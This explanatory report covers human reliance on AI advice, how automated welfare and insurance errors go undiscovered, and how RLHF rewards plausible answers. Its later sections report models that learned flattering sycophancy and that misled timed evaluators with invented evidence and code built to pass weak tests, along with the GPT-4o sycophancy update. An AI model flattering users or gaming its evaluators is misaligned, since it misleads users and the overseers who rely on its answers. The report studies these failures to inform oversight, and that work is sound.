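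Whether it is a mistake to rely on a flawed system depends on how well the person would do without it. In the group with no extra help, revised guesses moved towards the algorithm's advice in all 16 rounds. The algorithm was biased, but it was still closer to the truth than these participants' own first guesses in 14 of those rounds, so giving its advice some weight was a good decision for the average participant. Among people who saw the right answers, first guesses were closer than the algorithm's advice in 14 rounds.

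Biermann and colleagues gave another 302 people both the explanation and the right answers, and alternated the old pictures with ones whose dots were evenly spread. The same algorithm was accurate on the even pictures but not on the old ones, and participants followed it more closely on the even ones. So people can learn where a system works well, at least when they see the right answer every time and can recognise which kind of case they face.

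### Delegating to good and bad systems

Erlei and colleagues tested what happens when people can hand a decision over to an AI system, rather than just get its advice and make the final decision themselves. Each of their 330 participants faced 30 decisions about whether a skin mark was malignant, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, which economists would call "lemons", only 15%.

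Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and participants had to find out how many. They learned after each decision whether it was right. New systems then replaced the old ones, so nobody could find a good system and keep using it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label. All of the good systems had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones. With six bad systems, for example, choosing only among high scores leaves four good systems and two bad ones, so the choice is right (4 × 90% + 2 × 15%) ÷ 6 = 65% of the time.

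The next table compares the value of delegating with how often people delegated. The share delegated combines participants with and without labels, because the labels did not significantly affect it.

| Bad systems out of ten | Accuracy of a random pick | Accuracy of a pick with a high score | Share of decisions delegated | Extra right answers per ten decisions with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
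| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Based on earlier research, Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. A person of that ability should delegate every decision when three systems are bad and none when nine are. With six bad systems, she should delegate only if she can see the labels. Participants delegated more when more of the systems were good, but they adjusted far too little. They kept 40% of the decisions when the systems were mostly good and delegated a third when almost all were bad.

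Participants' beliefs were wrong in the same way, as they overestimated the number of bad systems when these were rare and underestimated it when they were common. Their estimates did not improve significantly over time. Participants did have some sense of their own ability, since those who could judge loans and reviews better than the AI systems tended to delegate less on those tasks.

The labels helped people choose better systems when they delegated. With six bad systems, this benefit made up for the increase from three bad systems. With nine, the labels still helped people avoid some bad systems, but a high score was more likely to belong to a bad system than to the good one. Participants also used the labels less well, and picked bad systems much more often than they needed to.

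Another 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, but also saw a rating of the data behind each, which let them identify the good system with certainty. They still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Always delegating would have given them an expected 27 right answers out of 30, and they averaged nearly five fewer. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as reasons, but the experiment didn't test them. A right answer earned only 10 pence, so some people may have preferred to do the tasks themselves.

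A buyer can therefore lose money by keeping a bad agent or by turning down a good one. The second loss is harder to see because no wrong decision by the agent appears in the records.

Feedback helped these participants less than it helped the people who estimated dots, probably because the dot estimators could reuse more of it. The number of dots in one picture is a fair guide to the number in the next, but learning that a system was wrong is not much use to someone who will soon stop using it. A company that uses the same agent every day is in a better position to learn from feedback, provided it finds out which decisions were wrong.

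In other respects, the experiment made bad systems easier to spot than they would be in practice. A system that gets 85% of yes-or-no questions wrong is worse than a coin toss, and a buyer who noticed the pattern could profit by doing the opposite. Commercial agents usually fail in a minority of cases, and their owners rarely learn whether each decision was right. The Anthropic market was more realistic in this respect, with real agents and modest differences in quality, but nobody can say what each person's bundle of goods was worth to them. People who didn't notice a worse bundle would give the same answers as people who didn't mind it. Only the dot experiment has both an exact right answer and large groups, but we can learn the least about agents from it, because people received advice on a task that none of them would pay for.

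### Do professionals do better?

Expertise seems to help people notice bad advice in their own field, but even experts can still miss it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

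Many AI systems can explain their answers, which might help an expert spot the bad ones. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 257 medical students in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. In each of 15 cases, the students divided 100 probability points among five possible drugs, saw GPT-4o's recommendation and then revised their answer. The model was right in about 73% of cases. Some students saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the medical reasoning behind it.

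The reasoning raised students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the model was wrong. Another version of the paper by Khanna and colleagues gives 4.3 and 4.6 points, so the direction of these effects is better established than their size. The researchers argue that the model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, while readers treat a good argument as a sign of a good answer. When the model was wrong, students who saw its reasoning still revised their beliefs as if the model were right 79% of the time.

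Warning students about uncertainty didn't protect them. Some students saw the model's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When the model was wrong, reasoning lowered these students' accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for students who saw a single recommendation. The largest drop, 12.4 points, was among students who knew more and had been suitably unsure. Reasoning still raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall because the model was usually right, but that average is a poor guide for someone whose job is to catch the errors.

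Explanation made people rely on the algorithm less in the dot experiment, but it made the medical students rely on the model more, probably because "explanation" meant different things in the two studies. The people who estimated dots learned how the algorithm worked, including its flaw, while the medical students read an argument for one particular answer. A buyer who asks a seller for "explainability" may get either kind, and neither reliably helped people tell good advice from bad.

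Persuasive text can also lead people to an option that is worse in every respect. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but significantly less.

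Professionals reject good advice from AI systems as well as bad. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares lay people judging art with participants in a professional dermatology task. When the AI system misled them, accuracy fell by 17.2 percentage points among the lay people and by 7.1 in the dermatology group. The dermatology group kept about 85% of their correct first answers when the advice was wrong, compared with 67% for the lay group. But when their first answer was wrong and the AI system was right, the dermatology group switched to the correct answer only about 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the lay group.

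The tasks differ too much to compare the two groups directly. Within the art task, however, people who were better at resisting misleading advice also tended to be less accurate when the advice was correct. Their resistance seems to have come partly from a general distrust of the advice. In another task, the AI system got worse partway through, and people's performance fell sharply and then only partly recovered.

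A 2024 trial shows how little professionals can gain from a good system. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. The result doesn't prove that physicians dismissed correct diagnoses, because some may have asked the model poor questions. But a hospital that looked only at its physicians' results would have concluded that the model was of almost no use.

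### Checking an agent's finished work

In most of these experiments, people saw a recommendation next to the problem and could form their own view. An agent often hands over finished work instead, and checking it is a separate task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes code with a defect that passed those checks.

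People readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and they were often highly confident when they missed them. Many had checked the code before approving it, but some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A manager who sees that a reviewer opened the file, ran some tests and approved the work therefore learns little about whether the reviewer could have found an error.

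This is probably worse when decisions are hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently. If that holds for agents, people will defer most when they have the least evidence that the agent is right.

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools about times when they had accepted an output without checking it carefully. Some did so on purpose because the task didn't matter much. One checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One of them started checking again after an AI tool cited an article that did not exist.

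## How long do wrong decisions stay undiscovered?

The discovery delay is the time between a wrong decision and someone recognising it as wrong. It can last months or years, whereas anyone can check within minutes whether a cited article exists. An agent may repeat the same wrong decision every day until somebody notices.

### Where complaints get stuck

A buyer who doesn't directly check decisions learns of errors mainly through complaints. A complaint can stop a repeated error only if someone sees a consequence of the decision and connects the two, the complaint reaches someone able to judge it, and someone then recognises that the case is one of many.

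Suppose the kitchen shop's agent still applies the old 30-day returns period. A customer who is refused a refund on day 45 sees the consequence immediately. But if the agent also pays some claims it should refuse, those customers have no reason to complain, and the shop sees only a slightly larger refund bill. Other consequences, such as a default on a bad loan, take months or years to appear.

Even the customer who was refused may not realise that the decision was wrong. The agent's message mentions a 30-day limit, and she keeps the kettle because she doesn't know that the shop has extended it. The shop may later notice fewer repeat orders and blame a competitor.

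If she does complain, the same agent may read her message, look up the same outdated figure and confirm the refusal. Or she may reach a call-centre worker who can apologise and offer a voucher but has no access to the order records.

Suppose a supervisor finally reads the terms, pays the refund and closes the ticket. This wrong decision has been discovered, but the agent will refuse the next customer for the same reason. If ten employees each correct one such refusal a month, each may think theirs was a one-off. Nobody will see the pattern until someone sorts the complaints by cause.

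An error can be discovered much faster if someone who can recognize it happens to look. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report on its welfare compliance system that it had agreed to pay the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to write. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book that didn't exist. He found other invented references and alerted the press. By October the government had published a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and Deloitte had agreed to refund part of the fee.

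These errors were in a written report, not in an agent's decisions, and they were unusually easy to prove. Yet neither Deloitte nor the department that commissioned the report caught them before publication. A reader who didn't know Rudge's field would have had little reason to look up the book.

### How errors build up

The number of wrong decisions that an agent makes before anyone recognises the pattern is:

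wrong decisions = decisions per day × error rate × days to discovery

With 2,000 decisions a day, an error rate of 1% and 90 days to discovery, 1,800 wrong decisions accumulate. If 1% of the people affected complain, only 18 of these cases will surface. The agent has made 180,000 decisions in that time, so the shop gets one justified complaint for every 10,000 decisions, which a manager could easily mistake for a sign of excellent service.

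The time to discovery depends on how many people complain. This agent makes 20 wrong decisions a day, and one in 100 leads to a complaint, or about one complaint every five days. Suppose the staff need five similar complaints before they suspect a pattern. The fifth will typically concern a decision from about day 25. If a complaint takes another 65 days to reach someone who can judge it, the staff will recognise the pattern around day 90, when 13 of the 18 complaints are still on their way.

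Let w be the number of wrong decisions per day, c the share that lead to complaints, k the number of complaints needed for discovery, and L the number of days each complaint takes to arrive. The time to discovery is L + k/(wc) days, and the number of wrong decisions made by then is wL + k/c. In this example, that number is 20 × 65 + 5/0.01 = 1,300 + 500 = 1,800.

The second part, k/c, doesn't depend on the error rate. If one person in 100 complains, it takes about 500 wrong decisions to produce five complaints, however long those decisions take to occur. Rare errors therefore do more damage than one might expect. If the error rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, the pattern would stay hidden for 315 days, and the agent would still make 630 wrong decisions in that time.

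This calculation assumes that the error rate is steady and that everyone affected is equally likely to complain. People who don't know their rights probably complain less, so an error that mostly affects them will take longer to discover. Complaints are also one-sided, because customers object to unjust refusals but not to unjust payments. A shop that corrects its agent only after complaints may gradually make it too generous. A buyer of an AI system can avoid both problems by checking a sample of decisions without waiting for complaints.

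### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In two government systems from the 2010s, wrong decisions went undiscovered for a long time. Both systems compared records and applied fixed rules. They were not modern AI agents, but they made decisions about large numbers of people with little or no human review.

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). It ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015. According to Government Technology, it falsely accused about 20,000 people of fraud in that time, or around 30 a day.

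Many of the errors came from averaging a quarter's wages over all 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and truthfully claims benefits for the other eight. Her wages average $500 a week, so she appears to have worked throughout and hidden her earnings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that, in a partial review of other fraud findings, 72% of those it reversed had resulted from this kind of averaging.

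Complaints could stall at almost any stage. MiDAS ruled on cases from as far back as 2007, so some people had to answer for claims they had made years earlier. People can hardly contest an accusation if they don't know what they are accused of, and the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give the accused proper notice. As a result, people missed the deadline to appeal (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017).

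People outside the agency helped expose the pattern. FOX 17, a local television station, had been reporting on false accusations for about a year when the auditor published a critical report in April 2016. The agency had stopped automatic rulings in August 2015, but it still had to find the people it had already wronged. In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had re-examined some of the 53,633 cases flagged as fraud and found the system wrong in 93% of those it re-examined. Someone MiDAS falsely accused in October 2013 could have waited three years for that result.

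The error rate depended heavily on which cases people reviewed. The auditor's 92% figure appears to describe appeals, only 8% of which upheld the agency's finding. The agency then reviewed about 28,000 further cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%.

If 93% of all 53,633 findings had been wrong, MiDAS would have produced about 50,000 false accusations. Adding the 20,000 that the agency acknowledged to 47.5% of the other 28,000 gives about 33,000. This estimate is rough, because the cases still awaiting review may have differed from those already reviewed.

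A reversal didn't prove that the claimant was honest. The agency reversed findings that relied on averaged wages unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers were slow to comply, so some of the people it cleared may have committed fraud. But an accusation based only on an average was still a wrong decision, because the agency didn't have the evidence for it.

Staff had taken part in these decisions, yet the agency later overturned 47.5% of those it reviewed, which suggests that human involvement does not reliably prevent wrong decisions. A person who looks at the same averaged wages as the system has little chance of noticing that the woman had lost her job.

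### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with a longer period. The Department of Human Services began it in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to the financial year 2010–11. It relied heavily on "income averaging", which the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found did not produce accurate results. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written by an expert who prepared a report for the commission, explains that the method failed for many people without regular full-time hours. Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A student who worked full time over the summer and claimed benefits during term could appear to have earned a steady wage all year.

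The robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is an average of about A$4,000 each. The scheme affected nearly 8,000 more people each month on average, but the monthly numbers must have varied because it started as a small pilot.

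Unlike many of the people MiDAS accused, some Australians got their complaints to someone able to judge them. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, and several oversight agencies held inquiries. The scheme nevertheless continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each tribunal decision could settle one person's debt while the department kept sending other people notices for debts calculated the same way.

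Slow discovery was only part of the problem. Several people with the expertise to judge income averaging had rejected it before the scheme ended, but the government kept using it. Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls it a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023). Robodebt was also a budget measure meant to recover money, so a high number of debts could look like success to the people running it.

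The government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022, nearly three years after the scheme ended, and Holmes reported in July 2023. The witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and finding the error and cancelling debts came too late for families like theirs.

### The dispute over nH Predict

Courts are still considering a more recent case from US health insurance. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth, compares patients with similar ones to estimate how much care they will need after leaving hospital, for instance in a nursing facility. It isn't a modern AI agent, and UnitedHealth's services arm, Optum, noted that naviHealth is not generative AI, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The main dispute is whether the tool makes decisions at all.

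The plaintiffs, who sued in November 2023, are patients, or the estates of patients, with UnitedHealth plans under Medicare Advantage, a private alternative to public Medicare insurance for older Americans. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had fractured his leg and ankle. The industry critic Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

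In the lawsuit, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians and threatened to dismiss employees who didn't follow the tool's estimates. They say that over 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. They also allege that the company keeps patients' complaints from reaching a final judgement by issuing a new denial soon after a patient wins an appeal, and by paying the few claims that get close to the end of the process. Their complaint, quoted in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), accuses the company of counting on patients' poor health and lack of knowledge to prevent appeals.

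UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a very different account, describing nH Predict as a tool for planning care. According to the company, the nurses and therapists who work as care coordinators may approve coverage but may not deny it. If they can't tell whether the care is medically necessary, they pass the case to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews it individually. If this account is correct, physicians made any wrong denials, but how much weight they gave the tool's estimate would still matter.

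No court has settled which account is true. In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). It let two contract claims continue, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from finishing the four-level appeals process, partly because the alleged loop of denials would make this futile. The ruling doesn't confirm the loop or the 90% figure, because a judge has to assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

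The District Court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' judgement. The order expressly left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions. It also cites a 2024 report by US Senate staff, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That increase doesn't show how many denials were wrong. It also doesn't show how much of the change was due to the tool rather than naviHealth's other work, because naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time.

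In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group again denied the main allegations, including those about reversals, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The court had not yet certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other patients. In May, the District Court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. These dates may have moved, because in the District Court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued on 1 September, the judge gave the plaintiffs' experts until 14 October and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps. Lokken was injured in 2022, so his family may wait more than five years for a verdict on whether the decision broke the contract.

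### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

The 90% figure often quoted as nH Predict's error rate is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed. Potter traces the figure to the lawsuit and adds that, according to the plaintiffs, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures were right, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980 denials, so even if every appeal reached the right result, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

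Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which pushes the reversal rate above the true error rate. Suppose 500 of 10,000 denials are wrong, and one in ten of the wrongly denied patients appeals, compared with one in 1,000 of the others. There will be about 60 appeals. If only the 50 justified ones succeed, the reversal rate will be about 83%, even though 5% of the denials were wrong. But the patients with the most to lose may be too ill to appeal, or may die first, so some of the worst errors may never appear in the figures.

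The same gap exists across Medicare Advantage, whether or not insurers use AI. In 2024, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment). KFF, a US health policy organisation, found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that patients or providers appealed 11.5% of these denials. Insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, which is about 380,000, or 9.3% of all denials. If every reversal corrected an error, between 9.3% and 98% of all denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were.

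Some reversals don't correct an error. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked the right documents, so the insurer could have been right both to refuse it and to approve it later. The appeals process also affects how often denials are reversed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of standard denials on appeal in Medicare Advantage, but 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes. In Medicare Advantage, any denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may encourage insurers to look harder at weak denials before upholding them. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so the public can't tell whether a percentage is based on ten cases or 10,000.

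A random sample of denials gives a better estimate because it includes people who never complained. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, had experts review 250 prior-authorisation denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13% of such denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them. More than 80% of appeals succeeded that year, according to KFF's figures. Advisory Board (2022), a healthcare research firm, reports that insurers had reversed only about 3% of the prior-authorisation denials, so most of the wrongful ones had apparently stood.

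## Why do human raters and AI judges reward plausible answers?

Companies rely on ratings to build and choose AI systems, so mistakes that nobody notices also affect how they do both. A plausible answer is one that looks right to the person or AI judging it, whether or not it is right. A judge who can't tell a plausible wrong answer from a correct one gives both the same score. If a developer then changes the system to raise its scores, part of the gain may come from answers that only look better.

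Suppose the kitchen shop tries two refund agents on 100 claims each, and the manager approves or rejects each decision after a quick look. Agent A decides 90 claims correctly but explains its decisions badly. The manager approves 80% of its correct decisions and 20% of its wrong ones, 74 in all. Agent B decides only 80 claims correctly but gives confident, polite reasons. She approves 95% of its correct decisions and 70% of its wrong ones, 90 in all. She buys B because she approved more of its decisions, although it makes twice as many mistakes as A.

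The seller of B now has little reason to fix B's wrong decisions. Correcting one raises its chance of approval only from 70% to 95%, so it takes four corrections to gain one approval on average. If the seller instead made the reasons for wrong decisions as convincing as the reasons for correct ones, B would gain five approvals without improving any of its decisions.

Higher scores often reflect better decisions, since correct answers tend to look right. The scores become misleading when an answer's appearance is easier to improve than its substance.

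### How training on ratings works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a language model after it has learned from a large body of text. It usually has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a number, called its reward.
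3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point.

The reward model is an AI judge that scores answers in place of the raters, because asking a person about every practice answer would cost too much. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. If people pick A 60% of the time, r_A − r_B is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

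In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out what happens when raters slightly favour sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. In their idealised model, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward, and β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards.

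Say a customer wrongly believes that her kettle has a ten-year guarantee. Before training, the model agrees with her in 30% of its replies and corrects her in the rest. Raters prefer the agreeable reply 60% of the time. If all agreeable replies have one reward and all corrections another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β:

| Strength of training (β) | Replies that agree with the mistake |
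|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

Training has turned a mild preference among raters into a near-certainty in the model. The same process can also help the customer. If raters had preferred the correction 60% of the time, training with β = 5 would have cut agreement from 30% to about 5%.

The result also depends on how often the model agreed with the mistake before training. If it had done so only once in 1,000 replies, training with β = 5 would have raised the rate to less than 1%. The strength of raters' preferences matters too, not just how many comparisons each side wins. Suppose raters prefer agreement by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons but prefer the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The average reward then slightly favours correction, so weak training will reduce agreement. Strong training is harder to predict, because a few agreeable answers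 with very high rewards can outweigh the average.

Shapira and colleagues also tested how often publicly available reward models score answers that agree with a user's mistake above answers that correct it. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that went along with the mistake got the higher average reward.

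The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the reward model favoured it, and rarer on the others. The reward models favoured the truth on most prompts, even though every prompt contained a deliberate mistake. The test doesn't measure how often reward models favour agreement over truth in ordinary conversations, where many users have no false belief to agree with.

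Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters, ratings should be least reliable when the person who asked the question also grades the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but didn't test it. It would apply to a manager who grades an agent's answers to her own questions.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the kettle example, it is 0.41, the gap that the raters created. To apply the penalty, a developer must recognise agreement and know which beliefs are false. For many decisions that buyers want to delegate, nobody has that knowledge at the time of training.

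*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why more feedback may not cure sycophancy. If a system's internal model doesn't separate approval from accuracy, approval for a wrong answer matches what that model predicts, so the feedback gives the system no reason to change. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) argues that preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy in groups of models that work together.

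### An experiment with timed evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human feedback makes its wrong answers harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, and automatic tests, 34 per problem on average, determined whether the program was correct.

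The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience. Readers had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them. Programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and correct verdicts earned more money.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once using a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and once using a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they based the reward on passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

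RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but human evaluators approved their answers more often. The last two columns of the table show how often evaluators approved wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
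|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first reading setting, the share of all verdicts that were wrong rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after RLHF, which is worse than random guessing. Less effort doesn't explain the change. Programmers spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

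RLHF had changed the wrong answers in ways that got them past people's usual checks. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests. They were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators depended more on their tests. In the reading task, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

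A later check of the code casts doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. When the critics reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

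Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage and used a newer language model that could process it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passage.

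Wen and colleagues defended their design in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that popular training software often shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They had withheld the passage from one of the reward models to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. The original paper mentions neither choice, so its readers had no reason to think the set-up was unusual.

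The programming result stands because the critics repeated only one of the three settings and had no human evaluators, but it is in some doubt because the software also cut off about a third of the programming problem descriptions. Together, the two studies suggest that what the judge can see matters more than RLHF itself. A reward model that couldn't see the passage could only reward persuasion, while training against one that could see it made the model more accurate. A manager who rates her refund agent's messages without opening the order records has the same problem as the reward model that couldn't see the passage.

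### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can encourage a model to mislead people. They distinguish paid raters, who judge answers to other people's questions, from users, who judge answers to their own. They note that the problem has already occurred in products trained on users' feedback.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

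Most of the evidence before the launch was favourable. OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with other users', also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of the tests required before release measured it.

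OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' impressions were reason enough to hold back the update. It launched the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

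OpenAI then changed its release process. Problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability can now block a launch even if the A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is experts' judgement. OpenAI also promised specific tests for sycophancy, a trial phase for volunteers, and announcements that list an update's known limitations.

OpenAI published no figures from the tests and called its explanation an early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. But people's approval was misleading even for a working product with a large team behind it.

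It took only a few days to discover the problem, partly because flattery is easy to recognise once many people compare notes. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Wrong refusals by a refund agent that gives polite, convincing reasons would be harder to notice, since each customer sees only her own case.

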